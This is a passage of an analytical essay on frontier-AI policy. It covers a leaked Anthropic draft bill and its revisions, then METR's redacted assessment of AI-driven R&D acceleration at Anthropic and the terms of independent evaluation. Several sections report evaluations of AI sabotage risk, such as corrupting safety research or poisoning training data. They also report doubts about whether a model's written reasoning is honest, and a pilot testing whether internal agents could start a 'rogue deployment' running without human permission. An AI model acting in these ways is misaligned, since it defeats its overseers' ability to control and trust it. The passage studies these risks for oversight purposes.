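Once public, the draft also drew the opposite complaint. David Sacks said its lower threshold for counting as a frontier model could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

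Many of these faults were in the exact wording. A reader of the June framework could agree that a court should be able to stop a dangerous model, but would not know from it what the court would have to weigh. The congressional offices that received the draft could have found these problems, and perhaps some did. But they could not easily ask outside experts about a confidential document, and its critics had only a few weeks before the midterm elections to find out that it existed.

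### Did the leak improve the bill?

Cimino replied on 18 October, two days after Politico's article. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would rewrite it to make it clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which Anthropic had taken from California law. The company would propose requirements for evaluators and look for ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. He still defended a meaningful court standard as protection against abuse, but accepted that it must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

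Amodei's public outline of 30 November went further. He wanted federal law to set a minimum and let states adopt stricter rules. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), on the Greek site InfoCom, reported that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm. The outline also included a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model could help improve its successors, compared with the 14 days Anthropic planned to try voluntarily.

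| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Licensed evaluators | Registered evaluators without a licence | Government agencies or licensed evaluators |
| Stopping a model | Government emergency power | Federal court order at the Commerce Department's request | Power to block training or use under set conditions |
| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them and states cannot suspend models | States may adopt stricter rules |

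The timing suggests that the leak led to at least the first concessions. Cimino made them before the midterm elections and answered the critics point by point. The leak's role in the November outline is less clear. Anthropic had already been working on how to turn Amodei's September essay into policy. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, so a compromise written for a Republican Congress was no longer the obvious starting point.

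The FRONTIER Act's development also suggests that the election had an influence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking her bill that month so that it would override only less strict state laws, even though nobody had leaked it. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Anthropic might therefore have moved in the same direction without Politico's article, but probably later and with less explanation.

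An outline is also easier to improve than a law. It can include a government power to block a model without specifying how strong the evidence must be, the point that angered Calvin in October. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that by early December lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. The leak had changed what Anthropic said it wanted, but it had not yet led to legislation.

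### A draft published on purpose

Obernolte and Trahan had sought early comments another way, by publishing a discussion draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping effect on state laws. The bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would still override state laws on frontier AI. Publishing a draft early does not ensure that its sponsors will accept the main criticism, but it lets everyone see the disagreement before a vote.

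Anthropic could have done the same with little downside. It was asking for a public law, so the terms would have become public eventually, and it had no foreign government's confidence to protect. It also gave up the chance to explain the text by circulating it quietly. Bullock suggested that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. Zvi instead concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of rules enforced against itself than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. If Anthropic had published the draft with its reasons, readers could have debated that choice without having to guess the motive.

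Some privacy is still useful in lawmaking. A Republican willing to accept strict audits in return for limits on state laws may need to find out whether a Democrat would take the deal before proposing it in public. They can discuss it privately and still publish the text well before the vote. Zvi feared that Anthropic's bill would pass in the short session between the election and January, when the old Congress still sat and critics would have had little time to read it.

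### After a leak

A leak can make people less candid the next time. Suppose a negotiator has an offer that would raise the chance of an agreement by 20 percentage points. The agreement is worth 10 units to her side, so making the offer is worth 2. If the offer becomes public too early, the reaction at home will do her side 5 units of harm. She should make the offer only if she thinks the chance of a leak is below 40%. If a leak elsewhere raises her estimate from 10% to 50%, she will keep the offer to herself, and both sides may lose an agreement they wanted.

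The Geneva report probably did less damage of this kind than Politico's. It revealed that people had met and roughly what they discussed, but it did not attribute a concession to anyone by name, whereas Politico published a company's exact proposals. Other developers may respond by briefing lawmakers orally, which would leave outsiders with even less to check, or by publishing their drafts themselves. Amodei published his November outline himself, writing that "the public deserves to see our thinking, our actions, and our policy recommendations" (quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

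The harm from exposure also depends on the proposal. A company that expects its draft to leak has a reason to leave out clauses it could not defend in public, such as Anthropic's one-sided instructions to the court. In talks between the United States and China, fear of a leak could discourage negotiators from offering a concession that both publics would accept as part of a finished agreement but would reject if they heard about it on its own.

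## The METR report on Anthropic and its withheld evidence

A company unwilling to publish sensitive evidence can show it to a trusted outsider and let the outsider publish a judgement. Anthropic tried this with METR, the non-profit evaluator that now also has staff inside the company. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

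### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything would soon prevent further acceleration. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly. METR's staff worked on these questions from 12 August to 29 October. According to a summary that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave them:

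- test scores of unreleased models, with some of the tasks
- figures on the computing power used in training and how efficiently Anthropic used it
- counts of code written and money spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand that excluded the most sensitive ones

In a few cases Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share even with METR. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believed that nobody at Anthropic knew more than these two about measuring the acceleration, but they also worked for the company METR was assessing.

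Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. These models made it hard to maintain that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A sceptic could have made that case from the public models alone, as thezvi points out.

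### How much faster

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that Anthropic made as much progress on these tests in one year as in the previous two.

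METR's overall judgement was less precise. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow, making any later rate look fast. However, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated the increase in new models' real-world effect.

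METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, about 80% according to Infobae, with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so without the added help from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

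Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, people who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a speedup for individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. For example, if a 100-day project consists of 60 days of coding and 40 days of waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times as fast shortens the project to 45 days, so the company works only about 2.2 times as fast.

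METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this, because its view of those limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Its team disagreed about the acceleration, though most people on the project came to believe the pace had roughly doubled.

### What METR could say about the gaps

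The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing parts. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

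These terms protected METR's conclusions much better than they protected the argument for those conclusions. METR accepts in the report that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, given the importance of the questions. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints the report's text in German.

Much of the withheld evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. This makes the redactions more serious, because METR had to choose between interpretations and outsiders can see little of what it rejected or why. The public could accept a simple measurement without seeing the evidence, since any competent evaluator would report the same result. The redactions matter most in the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether development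 will soon speed up further.

### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied on X the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. But he thought that sharing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He believed Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

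The argument is convincing for some evidence. If METR had learned that one way of using AI agents produced most of the gain, publishing a description would have let every competent rival try it within weeks. The argument is weaker for evidence that mainly shows how confident METR should be, such as where its staff disagreed or how they weighed interviews against test scores. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the withheld evidence was of each kind.

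McCandlish's two reasons are also hard to separate, because almost any fact that would speed up a rival is commercially valuable too. According to thezvi, METR's only recourse is to say what access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether findings depended on that material. This does not give METR a right to argue that a particular redaction protects Anthropic's business more than the public. Keeping a method from rivals also does not slow Anthropic, which can go on using it.

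thezvi accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but wanted Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A congressional committee does not build AI, so under McCandlish's road-map argument the only reason to refuse it the full report is the danger of a leak. That danger is real, since Anthropic's draft bill had leaked less than three weeks earlier.

### What a rival could learn from the headline number

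Rivals still learned from METR's public conclusions that a company could double its pace without growing its training compute any faster than before, that most of the current gain probably came from using AI, and that METR had seen no obstacle likely to stop progress within a year. This could be the kind of demonstration that Bostrom warned about, but by November 2026 the leading developers hardly needed it. OpenAI had already said it was making strong progress towards a model that could do AI research, with a target date of March 2028.

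An outsider can also draw inferences from a single number. In July 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa tried this with Anthropic's announcement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions or conclusion. A competing developer could make a better estimate, because it can compare its own code output with its research output.

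A rival would probably care most about its position relative to Anthropic. Suppose it is six months behind, measured in work at the old pace. If Anthropic has doubled its speed and the rival has not, the gap will grow to 18 months of work after a year. If both have doubled their speed, the gap will still be six months of work, which the rival could cover in three. Each rival knows its own speed, so it can use METR's number to help tell which case it is in. Whether it then cuts safety work or stops trying to catch up depends on the race, and the models of capability disclosure support both outcomes.

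The details about unreleased models may be more useful to a rival than the growth rate. Three training runs that finished between July and October suggest how quickly Anthropic was producing new models, and show that it was further along than its public products suggested. Anthropic had disclosed some of this itself in its August 2026 risk report. On a test of how well AI can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

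Rivals also need some of this information to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that an evaluator could report how fast a firm was advancing without revealing its methods, and METR did almost exactly that. METR published its report a week after its work at Anthropic ended, soon enough for another company to react. To support Anthropic's pacing commitment, though, METR would have to measure this regularly and more precisely. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

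### Earlier reviews with less withheld

METR had more say over redactions a year earlier. In October 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could contribute to a later catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. METR read both the full and public versions. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons justified them, whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement.

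The cuts were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They included details of how the company trained its models and filtered their training data. METR found them justified, because publishing the details would plausibly have helped competitors and done little for safety or transparency.

One cut did matter to METR's assessment. Anthropic had removed information about how it ruled out dramatic differences in capability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. METR agreed that the figures should stay secret but recommended including a summary. The final version said that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Readers could at least see what kind of evidence existed and who had examined it, although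 METR could not directly verify the estimate.

The private exchange also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about whether the model's written reasoning was honest. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The significant problems METR listed fell from six in its earlier draft to three in its final review, and the minor ones fell from 17 to nine.

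METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had spoken to only one by publication. A non-disclosure agreement also required METR to submit its review to Anthropic before publishing, though Anthropic made no changes. These arrangements gave weak protection against a company that wanted to mislead its reviewer, but there is no sign that Anthropic did.

For a March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again read the unredacted text and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. A review in May showed that judging redactions does not cover evidence a company leaves out of its report entirely. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions in that section, according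 to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But the argument relied heavily on tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate.

In the original version of that review, METR (2026) criticized the published argument. Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer, and the survey was too small and crude to show much about the risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR had less other evidence in November, when it was relying partly on models that the public could not use.

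### Four companies and the right to leave

Between February and March 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

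None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. Each could remove or anonymise information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR found no important removals apart from those noted in the text. Each company could also withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its private information, so one that disliked the findings could have left without the public knowing it had taken part.

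METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes how wanting to be invited back affected METR's decisions. METR objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader concluded that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

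METR's finances give it some independence. It relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in commitments over six months. But the companies give METR free access to their models, which donors cannot replace.

### How far METR's word can replace the evidence

On 5 November METR also published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic had said in August that AI made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. METR compared the public report with a private version and other non-public data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported.

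Anthropic's statement about doubling may have been literally true. METR's doubling compares current progress with earlier years, and its October figures imply that the added help from AI made progress only about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 divided by 1.18). But a company can give the wrong overall impression with statements that are each defensible. Only someone who has seen the private version can notice this, and without METR the public would have had only Anthropic's account.

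METR's report is weaker evidence if a company could easily mislead METR. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled. If METR would report a real doubling 90% of the time and a false one 15% of the time, a report of a doubling should raise the reader's estimate to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.105), or 72%. But if Anthropic could select the data so that METR would report a false doubling 45% of the time, the estimate should rise to only 46%.

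It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. A finding of fast progress might attract investors, and METR published two weeks before the company sold shares to the public. But such a finding might also attract regulation and embarrass Anthropic's chief executive, who was calling for a slower pace. McCandlish said the project had begun earlier in the year, before Amodei's September essay. METR's change of mind is also some reassurance, because according to thezvi its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

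METR can therefore replace public evidence fairly well for a limited question, such as whether progress has sped up. Outsiders can use the answer without knowing the methods behind it. After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. METR is a much poorer substitute for public evidence about why progress is accelerating and what might stop it. Answering those questions requires choosing between theories, and a university researcher might think of one that neither METR nor Anthropic considered.

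Secrets that several companies share with an evaluator could leak from it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a serious leak would give companies a good reason to share less.

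### Terms that would make the arrangement stronger

Anthropic has already agreed to some better terms for METR's staff inside the company. That agreement, announced in October, allows only narrow redactions, and METR may dispute them in public. The acceleration study was a separate project that began earlier. Under the newer terms, Anthropic would have found it harder to remove most of the key evidence, and METR could have told readers which cuts it considered excessive.

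The day before that announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments and openness about limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026). Private interviews matter because company researchers helped collect and analyse the data in the acceleration study. An employee who doubts the official figures can say so more easily if no manager is listening. Companies should also give up the right to withdraw silently. If an evaluator names the participants at the start, the public will notice when one drops out.

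METR would need more people too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and that much of what they can access will go unread. He answered the comparison with bank examiners by pointing out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with staff who rotate.

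A second evaluator would help most if it chose its own data and the company had no say in its selection. In the example with a 15% rate of false reports, a second independent finding of a doubling would raise the reader's estimate from 72% to 94%. If both evaluators relied on the same figures from the same two Anthropic researchers, the second finding would add much less.

Anthropic could also agree to release each redacted passage after a fixed period, unless METR or a government body found it still dangerous. A research method that gives Anthropic an advantage in November 2026 may be standard practice two years later, and the road-map argument would then no longer justify hiding it. Readers would have to trust METR in the meantime, but they could eventually check its reasoning and decide how far to rely on its later reports.
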